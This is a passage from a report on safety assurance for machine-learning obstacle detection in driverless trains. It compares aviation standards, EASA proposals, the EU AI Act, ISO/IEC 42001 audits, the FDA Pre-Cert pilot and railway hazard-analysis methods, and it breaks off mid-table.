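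In aviation, the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing one standard under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation given at a meeting of the US aviation regulator, describes the seventh draft. The draft centres on the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models, the data processing they need to run, and the hardware or software that implements them. Assessors treat the constituent as "a single entity for assurance purposes". It may contain several pieces of hardware and software, or be a small part of one piece. Engineers follow ordinary aviation practice down to the constituent's boundary, and a new process for machine learning inside it.

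The draft also differs from VDE's view of AI as a third technology. SAE International and EUROCAE regard a model as software once it is in service, so it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They treat the supporting sensors, graphics processors, memory and data links as "random hardware", which suggests that engineers would assess them by their chance of random failure, like other electronics. That approach works for a memory chip that fails, but it may not be enough for a working camera whose colours differ slightly from those of the camera that recorded the training images.

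The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. It allows functions up to Development Assurance Level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, and leaves out information security and human factors. Developers cannot use it for a function whose hazard analysis requires a higher level. Obstacle detection for driverless trains would probably exceed an equivalent railway limit.

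SAE International and EUROCAE had planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE invited more until mid-September 2025 in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The group plans to publish use cases, supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, in June 2027.

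### EASA's proposals

Aviation authorities decide what evidence they will accept, whatever the standard finally contains. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been preparing its position in a series of concept papers. In Issue 02, from March 2024, EASA grouped the work into four building blocks. The trustworthiness analysis describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. AI assurance covers data, learning and the explanation of results. Human factors covers how people work with the system. Safety risk mitigation addresses the risk that remains when the other evidence is incomplete. A separate chapter sets out what EASA expects of the organisations involved, including their staff's competence.

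These blocks are kinds of work and do not nest inside one another. EASA uses the word "level" to describe the degree of automation. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) defines Level 0 as automated information gathering with no link to decisions, Level 1 as assistance to people, Level 2 as cooperation between people and AI, and Level 3 as advanced automation with little or no real-time human intervention. A driverless train would resemble Level 3, but it would still need evidence about its organisation, application, component and model.

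EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on a system. In the same paper, it applies this principle to software tools. A tool needs qualification if engineers rely on its output for safety-related work without a full, independent check, but may not need it if they check all the output this way. A railway supplier using an automatic image-labelling tool would face the same choice, since labelling errors could enter both the training data and the verification data.

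Passing requirements down to the learned part remains difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into evidence about an AI constituent. Developers have to define the operational domain of the whole system, then a narrower operational design domain (ODD) for the constituent, then its neural networks, and keep the three traceable to one another. For example, they have to translate "approach in rain" into drops on the lens, reflections on the runway and lower contrast before a data team can collect suitable images. Ladj and Boussif describe the same top-down process for railways but don't detail the steps.

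EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal sets general requirements for systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). The public comment period closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and took comments until 12 August. Applicants can use these documents to prepare for discussions with EASA, but none is binding yet.

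Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes a more basic objection from the pilots' association ECA, which calls systems "unsuitable" if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Applied strictly, this criterion would exclude most large neural networks, however well they performed in tests. EASA is less strict and asks for a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context.

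### Assessing products and auditing their makers

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Germany, provides a catalogue for assessors who receive a more or less finished product. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, the assessor analyses the risks, sets criteria, examines the developer's measures and judges whether they are sufficient. The catalogue groups those measures under data, AI component, embedding and operation.

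Poretschkin and colleagues define the parts of an AI system more exactly than Ladj and Boussif do. The model is the learned mathematical object. The AI component adds the processing immediately before and after the model, and is still a mathematical object that includes no camera or computer. The embedding is the conventional software and equipment around the component, including monitors and interfaces. The AI application is the complete function from input to output in a particular context. In an autonomous car, Poretschkin and colleagues count consistency checks on a pedestrian detector's output as part of the application, but not the software that plans the route. By the same reasoning, a train's obstacle detection application would include a check against the map but not the brakes. Ladj and Boussif's application level covers more, because the hazards at that level depend on whether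 the train stops.

Poretschkin and colleagues agree that context decides how good a result must be. They cite the example of machine translation, which developers often measure with the BLEU score, a metric that rates the output from 0 to 100 by comparing it with human translations. The recommended minimum is 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters, so a model with a score of 40 would pass for the posts but fail for the letters.

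The catalogue concentrates on risks that come from AI and is meant to supplement other assessments. It leaves out code quality, hardware security and safety risks from the embedding. It also assumes that an application has only one AI component and does not address how several interact. The regional train runs several learned detectors in parallel, so a supplier could assess each one with the catalogue but would still need another method for the fusion stage.

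Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Luciano Floridi propose three kinds of audit in *Auditing large language models* (2023), starting with the company that develops the model. A governance audit examines the company's procedures, including who is accountable for what. A model audit tests the model's performance, robustness, security and truthfulness before release. An application audit examines each product built on the model, including its effects on users over time. Each audit supplies information for the others, so application auditors would use a weakness found in the model to decide what to examine.

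The proposal has no layer for sensors or on-board computers, which matter much less to a text service than to a train. It also separates the model from its use more sharply than the engineering standards do, because the developer of a language model cannot know all the products that others will build with it. As a result, a model audit can establish what the model tends to do but not whether a particular use is safe. A railway supplier that trains a network for one purpose has less reason to accept that limitation. It would face the same problem if it adapted a purchased general image model to detect obstacles, since nobody would have built or tested the original for railway use.

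### How the AI Act spreads its duties

The AI Act assigns most of its requirements for high-risk systems to the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act does not organise these requirements by level, but four of its articles come close to Ladj and Boussif's division.

At the organisation level, Article 17 requires the provider to have a written quality management system that covers, among other things, design control, testing, data management, incident reports and staff responsibilities. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are developing a standard to support this duty. The draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), includes annexes that relate it to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that Ladj and Boussif recommend.

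Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Most of this belongs to the application level, but the provider must know how its customers operate to identify these risks properly.

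Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which the system will be used. A data set of German railway lines might therefore be adequate for a system used in Germany but not for one used in Norway. Although the data are used to develop the model, they have to be judged against the application.

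Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no numerical minimum. The provider must state the accuracy and its metrics in the instructions for use. These requirements apply to the AI system, not to the model alone, and the provider may achieve robustness with backup or fail-safe arrangements. Adding a second detector or a conventional checker could therefore count towards compliance even if the network stayed the same. The Act has separate rules only for general-purpose models, such as large language models.

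The Act calls companies that use a high-risk system deployers and gives them fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs. A railway operator that buys a detector from a supplier is in a similar position, except that railway safety law already makes the operator responsible for running its trains safely.

### Trains, cars and aircraft under sectoral law

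These articles do not, however, apply directly to trains, cars or aircraft. The Act as adopted in 2024 divides EU product legislation into two lists. For products on the first list, which at that time included medical devices and lifts, providers must meet the high-risk requirements directly. The second list contains the laws on railway interoperability, motor vehicles and civil aviation. The Act requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts future rules under these laws. Article 106 does this for railways, Article 108 for civil aviation, and Articles 107 and 109 for motor vehicles. A manufacturer of driverless trains will therefore encounter the requirements in whatever form the drafters of railway specifications give them.

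EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, and intends it to support AI in the areas of aviation that Article 108 names. EASA based it technically on its own concept paper, so the proposed rules combine the Act's requirements with aviation practice. Railway and vehicle regulators could do something similar with their own safety standards.

The instruction covers only Section 2 of the Act, which sets requirements for applications, data and systems in its articles on risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The Act's main requirement for organisations, the duty to run a quality management system, is in Section 3, which the sectoral laws do not have to take into account. The gap is smaller in practice because railway companies already need safety management systems and aircraft designers need approval as organisations. But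 those arrangements largely predate machine learning, and nothing in the Act itself obliges regulators to extend them to matters such as retraining or data governance.

The dates have also changed. The European Commission proposed an amendment in November 2025 that also covered the main aviation regulation, and the final version entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products. Neither is the deadline for a driverless train to satisfy Article 15, which will depend on when the EU changes the railway rules and what transition period it allows.

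### Where the schemes disagree

The table matches each scheme to Ladj and Boussif's four levels. The match is approximate, and several entries cover only part of a level.

| Scheme | Organisation | Application | Component | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Management of company, project and released product | Solution level | System level, plus hardware and software at the technology level | AI element made with a blueprint |
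| SACE 1.1 | None | Operating context and upper tiers | Lower tiers, as far as sub-system requirements | Left to AMLAS |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety management | Hazards of the whole vehicle, mainly from existing standards | AI system and its components | AI model, with a separate lifecycle for data |
| EASA proposals | Separate provisions for organisations | Trustworthiness analysis and human factors | Part of AI assurance, and risk mitigation | Learning assurance |
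| ED-324/ARP6983 draft | None | Existing aviation safety process | Machine learning constituent, including its hardware | Inside the constituent |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Some procedures, mainly for operation | AI application up to its output | Embedding, and processing around the model | Model and data |
| Three-layer audit | Governance audit | Application audit | None | Model audit |
| AI Act | Article 17 | Article 9 | Article 15, for the whole AI system | Article 10, for data |

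Only the three-layer audit treats the organisation as a full level, as Ladj and Boussif do. VDE and ISO/PAS 8800 treat management as work that accompanies every stage, and EASA gives organisations their own chapter outside the four building blocks. These arrangements fit the structure of the evidence better, because a company does not contain a detector in the way a train does. SACE and the aviation draft have no organisational level because they assume that other processes cover the organisation. An assessor who relies on either has to confirm that such processes exist and cover AI.

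The documents also differ on whether a component includes hardware. Ladj and Boussif include sensors and computers in the component, along with the software. VDE treats hardware as a separate technology, developed alongside AI, and joins the two at the system level. The aviation draft includes the implementing hardware in the constituent, while the Fraunhofer catalogue leaves hardware security to others. These differences matter when developers compress a network to run on a small on-board computer, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. The compressed network may miss people whom the original detected, and a score that the model team obtained on its own machines would not show this. Poretschkin and colleagues define the AI component without hardware, but their tests require an implemented application, sometimes installed in the end product, so an assessor could still discover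 the problem.

The schemes also differ on whether to assess the model by itself. Ladj and Boussif do, as do Mökander and colleagues. *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), from the ship classification company Bureau Veritas, also separates evaluating a model from validating the system that contains it. SAE International and EUROCAE make the constituent the unit of assurance, and Poretschkin and colleagues assess the complete function rather than the model in isolation. Testing the model separately is useful because developers can do it early and repeat it easily after every round of training. But the result can support a claim about the component only if the supplier also records the image processing, the compressed version of the network and the computer used in the test, and whether they are the same as on the train.

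## Audits and records of the organisation

Whether a supplier keeps such records, and repeats its tests when the network changes, depends on how it manages its work. Assessors at organisation level examine this mainly through documents, interviews and samples of past work.

### What assessors examine

ISO/IEC 42001 covers most of the usual subjects, and Davies goes through them clause by clause in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. A company must define roles and authorities, ensure people are competent for them and keep evidence of that competence. For the regional train, an assessor might ask who may approve a new version of the detector, and whether that person understands both neural networks and braking. The company must also manage how it acquires and prepares data, and know the data's quality and origin. An assessor can check this by tracing one batch of training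 images back to the railway line, the camera and the labellers' instructions.

Supplier control matters because a railway operator will rarely build its own detector. The standard requires companies to allocate responsibilities along the supply chain and to check that purchased AI fits their own approach. Staff need a way to report concerns, and the company needs to know which incidents it must report to outsiders. An assessor could take one missed obstacle from the log and find out who investigated it and whether the images reached the model team. An empty log may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody reports problems.

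FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) lists change-control practices that the agency saw at medical software developers. These developers rerun earlier tests after every change, have experts approve the results and use risk to decide whether to return to a previous version. A learned detector needs particular care, because retraining can alter its output on any image, even one unrelated to the reason for the change.

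Safety culture is the hardest subject to document. A written procedure for raising concerns does not show that staff feel safe using it. FDA staff therefore spoke to people in engineering, clinical affairs, customer service and human resources, and looked for programmes that went beyond basic training in procedures. *AI_TAF* (2025) presents a risk assessment method in which a risk manager rates AI teams on qualities such as responsibility, resilience and collaboration, and the ratings are combined into a weighted score. *AI_TAF* describes the scoring as heuristic, and it has not yet been validated. Teams that know how the score will be used also have a reason to make a good impression.

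### The steps of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit

The company first decides what its AI management system covers. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard's concept of an organisation as quite flexible, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, holds a certificate that covers a stated list of services. A railway supplier's certificate might therefore cover its office software but not its obstacle detector, so the operator should read the certificate's scope first.

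Next, the company assesses its AI risks and the possible effects of its systems on people and society, including foreseeable misuse. It chooses controls from the standard's list and justifies each one it includes or leaves out. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), by an auditor at the certification company Schellman, gives the total as 38 controls under nine objectives. The company must also audit itself and have its managers review the results.

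The external audit has two stages. In the first, which usually takes a day or two, the auditor reads the policies and other documents and judges whether the company is ready. In the second, which takes one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, watches processes and collects evidence that they work as described. The certifier issues the certificate once the company has dealt with any nonconformities, meaning requirements it failed to meet. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter surveillance audits in the second and third years and a full audit for renewal.

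In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) broke the standard's main clauses into 159 audit questions. They tried the questions on Meridian Robotics, an invented operator of mobile robots, for which they wrote policies, registers and other records with deliberate gaps and contradictions. For example, Meridian had left the network that carries stop messages to its robots outside the scope of its management system, and had listed controls as implemented without any evidence that staff used them.

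Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 89.9%. The other 16 produced eight minor nonconformities, seven major ones and one suggestion for improvement. A real certifier would expect Meridian to correct the nonconformities before certifying it. The assessment linked 127 questions to governance and only 32 to particular parts of the robots' design or supervision, such as sensing or control.

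Surve and colleagues also scored each practice from 0 to 4 on several dimensions. They took the average of three of them as a measure of assurance:

A = (M + I + C) / 3,

where M stands for monitoring, I for improvement and C for coordination across the parts of the system. An average of at least 2.5 counted as high. A practice with scores of 2, 2 and 1 would average about 1.7 and could still conform to the standard. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers, or 34.3%, reached the high category, and other reasonable scoring rules gave between 22.4% and 46.2%. These percentages say nothing about real companies, because Surve and colleagues invented the company and devised the scoring. They do show how much the quality of a practice can vary within the same audit result.

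The result also depends on the auditor. Every year, accreditation bodies watch certifiers carry out an audit and review their methods. Sigman recalls that one organisation announced its certification before the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 had been published. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which supplements the general rules for auditing management systems with AI-specific rules for certifiers on competence, impartiality, audit time and other matters.

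### Certifying a company or a product

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company works, whereas a product certifier examines a particular product against technical requirements. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the certificate attests that the company has a documented, audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) adds that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. In principle, one certified supplier could accept a detector that misses 0.7% of people and another could accept one that misses 5%, if each followed its own procedure and no contract or law set a stricter limit.

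The standard also gives auditors little help in judging the technology. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a risk score for AI systems, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 contains no technical classification of AI failures and no scale for a system's exposure to risk. An auditor can confirm that the supplier holds regular meetings about detection errors without knowing whether the supplier has overlooked an important kind of error.

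Certifiers' rules are meant to keep certificates for management systems distinct from certificates for products. A passage from ISO 17021 quoted in *CB Registration Marks*, an online discussion among quality managers, forbids companies from putting the mark for a certified management system on a product or its packaging. However, ISO says that ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of wider certification schemes for AI products, so a railway could ask for both an audit of the supplier and a test of the exact detector it is buying.

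### Indicators over time

An audit records the state of a company on a few days each year, while indicators can show what happens in between. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to measure how well their management system performs but, as Davies notes, lets them decide what to measure. The FDA found that software developers used more than 250 overlapping indicators, which it grouped into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, product use, regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change), releases, rollbacks to earlier versions, services and security.

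Some of these would suit a railway with small changes. One measures how well a company anticipates its problems:

E = (problems that occurred and that the company had already identified) / (all problems that occurred).

Suppose an operator logs 40 detection problems in a year and its hazard analysis had listed 34 of them, so E is 85%. If E fell to 60% the next year, the operator should ask whether the line, the detector or its use had changed in ways the analysis did not cover. A rise would be harder to interpret, because the analysts may have learned more about the hazards or may have described them so broadly that almost anything counts as foreseen.

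Many indicators are ambiguous. More reports of missed obstacles may mean that the detector has become worse or that staff have become more willing to report. A supplier with many rollbacks may release careless updates, or may be quick to withdraw doubtful ones. The FDA also found that companies used different words and formulas for similar things, which makes it easier to follow one company over time than to compare several.

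The indicators are also difficult to combine into a single score. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, argue that trustworthiness cannot be measured in the strict sense, because there is no physical reference quantity to compare it with. They propose converting each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1 and combining the results with an agreed formula. The simplest formula is a weighted sum, but it assumes that the indicators are independent, and bad values can go unnoticed when good ones offset them.

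### Where AI management meets railway safety management

Railway companies already use their safety management systems to monitor safety, investigate and report accidents, and assess the risks of significant changes. An AI management system has its own incident log, competence records and change procedure. Ladj and Boussif leave open whether companies should merge the two systems or only define how they interact.

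*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the logistics company TVS SCS UK dealt with a similar overlap when it introduced an AI assistant based on a large language model. The company compared the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 with its existing management systems, including information security, quality, and health and safety, and built on the procedures that matched. This is easier among ISO standards because they share a structure, and Sigman notes that companies can even align their audits. The case shows that a company can combine the paperwork, but it doesn't show how to settle a conflict over safety, because the tool was an office assistant and not a system that can stop trains.

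Such a conflict could arise over a retrained obstacle detector. One workable arrangement would be to make the final decision on any AI change that could affect whether the train stops under the safety management system, using data records and test results from the AI management system. The AI team could handle a passenger-information chatbot on its own. Under this arrangement, the safety department would need people who can judge machine learning evidence, and many railways may have few of them at first.

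### The FDA's attempt to assess developers

From 2017 to 2022, the FDA tested whether knowledge of a developer could replace part of the review of its products. Medical software changes much faster than traditional devices, and the agency was regulating it under a legal framework dating from 1976. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the FDA planned to appraise a company, determine whether its product needed review before sale, carry out a shorter review if it did, and then follow the product's performance in use.

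The appraisals covered 12 elements, including leadership, risk management, change control, outsourced work and testing. Nine companies took part voluntarily. The number stayed below ten because US law requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more parties for the same information. The FDA could not make the companies supply anything beyond what existing law required.

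FDA staff first returned to applications they had already reviewed and replaced some of the software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. The summary worked best as either a brief statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report. Summaries of intermediate length left reviewers with more questions than before, especially those who had not seen an appraisal.

The FDA then planned to test the idea on new products. Each would go through De Novo review, a route for new types of device, and the FDA would compare the outcome with a mock application based on the appraisal. The normal review would still decide whether the product could be sold. The FDA found few suitable devices and concluded that this was not the best way to test the idea.

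The FDA learned from the appraisals that indicators of whether processes worked over time were more informative than written procedures alone, and that information about a company's development process could be used for several of its products. However, the first appraisals had no criteria set in advance, so their results were too vague for regulatory decisions. The FDA also found that an appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet say for which low-risk devices an appraisal alone would be enough.

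The pilot ended in September 2022, when the FDA said it would need new legal powers to run such a programme. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who had warned of this early on and felt vindicated. The FDA did learn about the limits of appraisals, so Jones (2022) was too harsh in complaining that the final report seemed to contain no key findings (*The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a mailing-list post whose title misnames the FDA). But the pilot leaves open whether a good appraisal predicts a safe product. The report does not compare the products of companies that did well in their appraisals with those of companies that did badly, and nine volunteers would have been too few for a reliable answer.

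### Certificates and injury rates

Better evidence on prediction comes from OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work and the basis of today's ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires processes rather than results, so it does not set a maximum number of injuries. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for US workplaces. BSI, a British certifier, says the research covered roughly 300 certified workplaces.

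The main difficulty was self-selection. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so a simple comparison would have credited the standard with differences that existed beforehand. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore matched certified workplaces with others that had a similar estimated likelihood of seeking certification. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups:

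effect = (after − before, certified) − (after − before, matched).

Suppose the certified group and the matched group both start with an average of 10 cases a year. The matched group falls to 9 and the certified group to 7.2. The effect is 1.8 fewer cases a year, which is 20% below the 9 expected without certification. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated a 20% reduction in injury and illness cases and a 24% reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work.

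This method controls for lasting differences between the groups, but not for other changes at the same time as certification. A new director might apply for the certificate and also replace dangerous machines, and the new machines might account for most of the improvement. Results from other countries are less encouraging. Among more than 5,000 Spanish firms, certification was only loosely related to accident rates, and it was more common in sectors with worse records. Six Iranian companies showed no clear drop in injuries during their certified years.

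If careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, this self-selection helps an operator identify them when choosing a supplier, even if the audit itself improves nothing. If a regulator made certification compulsory, careless companies would have to obtain a certificate too. The regulator would then lose most of that signal and have to rely on the standard itself to improve companies' practices.

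These results do not apply directly to AI. Workplace injuries are common enough to count, and the people hurt usually work for the certified company. A driverless train's most serious failures should be very rare, and the victims may be passengers or people on the track. If certified and uncertified operators ran equal mileage, researchers would need about 280 accidents in the certified group and 350 in the uncertified group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference at the 5% significance level. No railway would accept that many, so researchers would have to study near misses or errors in tests instead.

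Work on ISO/IEC 42001 from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns how companies adopt the standard and what it covers. *CORTEX* cites early research suggesting that adoption can improve governance and organisational practices, which is not the same as reducing failures. Surve and colleagues applied their 159 audit questions to the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. They could answer only 51 from the public record, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. Investigators write mainly about what went wrong, so this result was to be expected and does not show that an audit before the crash would have found the same problems.

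### How far to rely on the organisation

The best reason to assess organisations is that other evidence goes out of date. The supplier may retrain the network, a camera may be replaced by a newer model, or the operator may extend the service to a line with more level crossings. A laboratory that tested the detector two years earlier would not know about these changes. Only the companies involved can notice them in time, decide which tests to repeat and stop using the old results.

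A well-run company may still make an unsafe product. Its staff might follow every procedure and still collect too few images of people in the dark because nobody realised more were needed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that ISO/IEC 42001 audits whether management processes exist but does not address how well staff understand the systems. Davies, by contrast, stresses the standard's requirements on competence. Both points can hold, since a training record shows that an engineer completed a course on neural networks but not that the engineer can explain why this detector misses crouching workers. An auditor could ask several engineers to explain a recent failure, but would need to be able to judge the answers.

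Supporters of organisational assessment can accept the objection if they do not substitute the assessment for product tests. The FDA suggested a similar division of work, in which appraisals could shorten individual reviews while reviewers concentrated on what an appraisal cannot reveal. For a train operator, a supplier's good record might justify fewer repeat tests when an update changes only the format of the log files, but a retrained network would still need a complete test of how often it misses people.

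## Hazard and risk analysis of the application

A test of how often a retrained network misses people needs a pass mark. Analysts derive it at the application level by working out who could be harmed on a particular line, how, and how much risk the law accepts. An audit of the supplier cannot provide this pass mark.

European railways follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). The company that proposes a change carries out the risk assessment, and an independent assessment body checks its work. The full procedure applies only to significant changes. If no national rule defines significance, the company judges it by the worst credible consequence of a failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, and how easily the change can be monitored and reversed. The company must also take into account recent safety-related changes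 that it judged insignificant, so if it retrains its detector every month, it cannot assess each update in isolation.

### Describing the line

The company first defines the system's purpose, functions, boundaries, interfaces, environment and existing safety measures, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. For obstacle detection, the ODD describes much of the environment, and its level of detail affects which hazards analysts can find. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose ODD lists "doors". Lidar may not detect a translucent door, so the ODD has to mention materials too. Similarly, the ODD for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults.

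More detail also means more work, since ten features with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, therefore prefer a model that lists operation in rain and operation in the dark as separate requirements, instead of covering every combination. This keeps the analysis manageable, but someone still has to identify the hazards that arise only when conditions combine, such as raindrops reflecting the headlights at night.

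Hunter and colleagues also interviewed eight current and former railway workers in Britain. Two explained that drivers have to know the positions of signals and level crossings kilometres ahead, and that learning a new route takes weeks or sometimes months. An ODD copied from a car project would probably omit this knowledge. The interviewers asked about the strangest objects people had found on the track, which is a sensible way to extend a list that engineers would otherwise write from memory.

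Even a good list will be incomplete. Hawkins and colleagues recommend having people with different experience review it, simulating the scenarios, and comparing them with recordings from systems in operation. The regulation requires the company to identify "all reasonably foreseeable hazards" and enter them in a hazard record. The company can exclude very small risks from further analysis if it justifies doing so and keeps their combined contribution below a set share of the total risk.

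### Finding dangerous decisions

Hawkins and colleagues break each operating scenario into steps and mark the points where the system must decide. For each decision, analysts compare the real situation with the system's estimate of it and go through the possible actions. The table shows this analysis for the regional train as it approaches a place where a person may be on the track.

| Person on the track? | System's belief | Action | Outcome |
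|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Person present | Brakes fully | Safe if the distance is long enough, otherwise a collision at lower speed |
| Yes | Person present | Keeps its speed | Collision |
| Yes | Track clear | Keeps its speed | Collision |
| No | Person present | Brakes fully | Standing passengers may fall |
| No | Track clear | Keeps its speed | Safe |

A hazardous scenario combines the operating situation, the state of the environment and the decision, for example "the train is approaching at 100 km/h, a person is between the rails, and the train keeps its speed". Hawkins and colleagues leave out the system's belief about the environment because it is only a possible cause of the hazard. The two rows in which the train fails to brake for a person therefore describe one hazardous scenario with different causes. If the system failed to detect the person, engineers need to examine the sensors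 and the recogniser. If it detected the person, they need to examine the decision rules, and improving the recogniser's network would not help.

### Following the commands with STPA

In the table, the train is a single decision-maker, but a driverless train shares control with a remote operator, the signalling system and automatic train protection. STPA, the control-based method that Tonk and colleagues are adapting for railways, covers these relationships. They argue that older methods focus on failed components and simple combinations of failures, and so can miss accidents in which every part works as designed.

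STPA has four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to those actions. They usually check each command for four problems: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too early or continues it too long. For the regional train's emergency brake command, this produces the following hazards:

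- The train does not brake although a person is on its track.
- The train brakes hard on a clear track.
- The train brakes only after the last point at which it could have stopped.
- The train releases the brakes while the person is still on the track.

The fourth step is to work out why each of these might happen. The train might release its brakes too early because the person has moved too close for the camera to see them, or because the remote operator, watching delayed video, confirms that the line is clear. In the second case, the network, the video link and the operator may each have met their own specifications.

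Tonk and colleagues based their control structure diagram for GoA 2 trains on European legislation, technical specifications and research projects, then revised it using published studies. The diagram shows, for example, how planners send timetables to dispatchers and how automatic route setting commands the interlocking that sets the points and signals. They left unsafe control actions and loss scenarios for later work.

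The study provides a basis for hazard analysis, but no evidence yet that STPA finds more railway hazards than other methods. Its diagram describes a GoA 2 train, which has a driver who watches the track, so it omits the control loop that matters most here, from obstacle sensors to automatic braking. Tonk and colleagues expect the method to be particularly useful for changes between grades of automation during a journey, once the diagram covers driverless trains.

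### Three ways to accept a risk

Once analysts have listed the hazards, the regulation gives the company three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. The company may choose among them or combine them, and the assessment body may not impose one.

A code of practice is a written set of rules that controls a hazard when people apply it correctly. It must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway sector, or the company must justify it to the assessment body. If a suitable code covers a hazard, the company can accept the risk without further analysis. This works well for brakes and wiring, but Thomas and Conrad find no generally accepted set of rules for safety-critical machine learning in railways or any other industry.

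The company can also compare the new system with a reference system that has already proved acceptably safe in use. The two must have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar operational and environmental conditions. Driverless metros cannot serve as the reference because they run in protected environments. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that a human driver can. The regulation requires only similar functions, so a machine need not copy everything a driver does. Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. For a train that relies on lidar, the company would have to show in another way that the system is at least as safe as the driver.

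For hazards that neither method covers, the company estimates the risk explicitly. Since a 2015 amendment, the regulation has set design targets for technical functions whose failure could lead directly to an accident. If the accident would typically kill several people and affect many, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the function fails at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. If the accident would affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷. The company can use a less demanding target if it shows that barriers outside the system, such as fences, provide the same level of safety.

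According to *European railway safety legislation*, from Britain's rail regulator ORR, the amendment introduced these targets to distinguish the risks of technical systems from operational risks and the overall risk to the railway. A limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for an electronic function therefore applies to failures of that function, not to how often trains may hit people. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. In an April 2026 note in its *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, the British rail safety body RSSB said it was still expecting an updated version.

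A learned detector does not fit these targets easily. The regulation defines a systematic failure as one that recurs under particular inputs or environmental conditions, and a network that misses crouching people fits this definition well. Besides meeting the hourly target, the company must control such failures through safety and quality processes from commonly acknowledged standards, but no such standards exist for machine learning in railways. In a presentation, safe.trAIn (2025) similarly says that no standard contains a generally accepted method for AI to fulfil a safety integrity level (SIL).

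### Why the train figures conflict

Thomas and Conrad collect several numerical targets and performance figures for automated trains. At first sight, they disagree by factors of thousands.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
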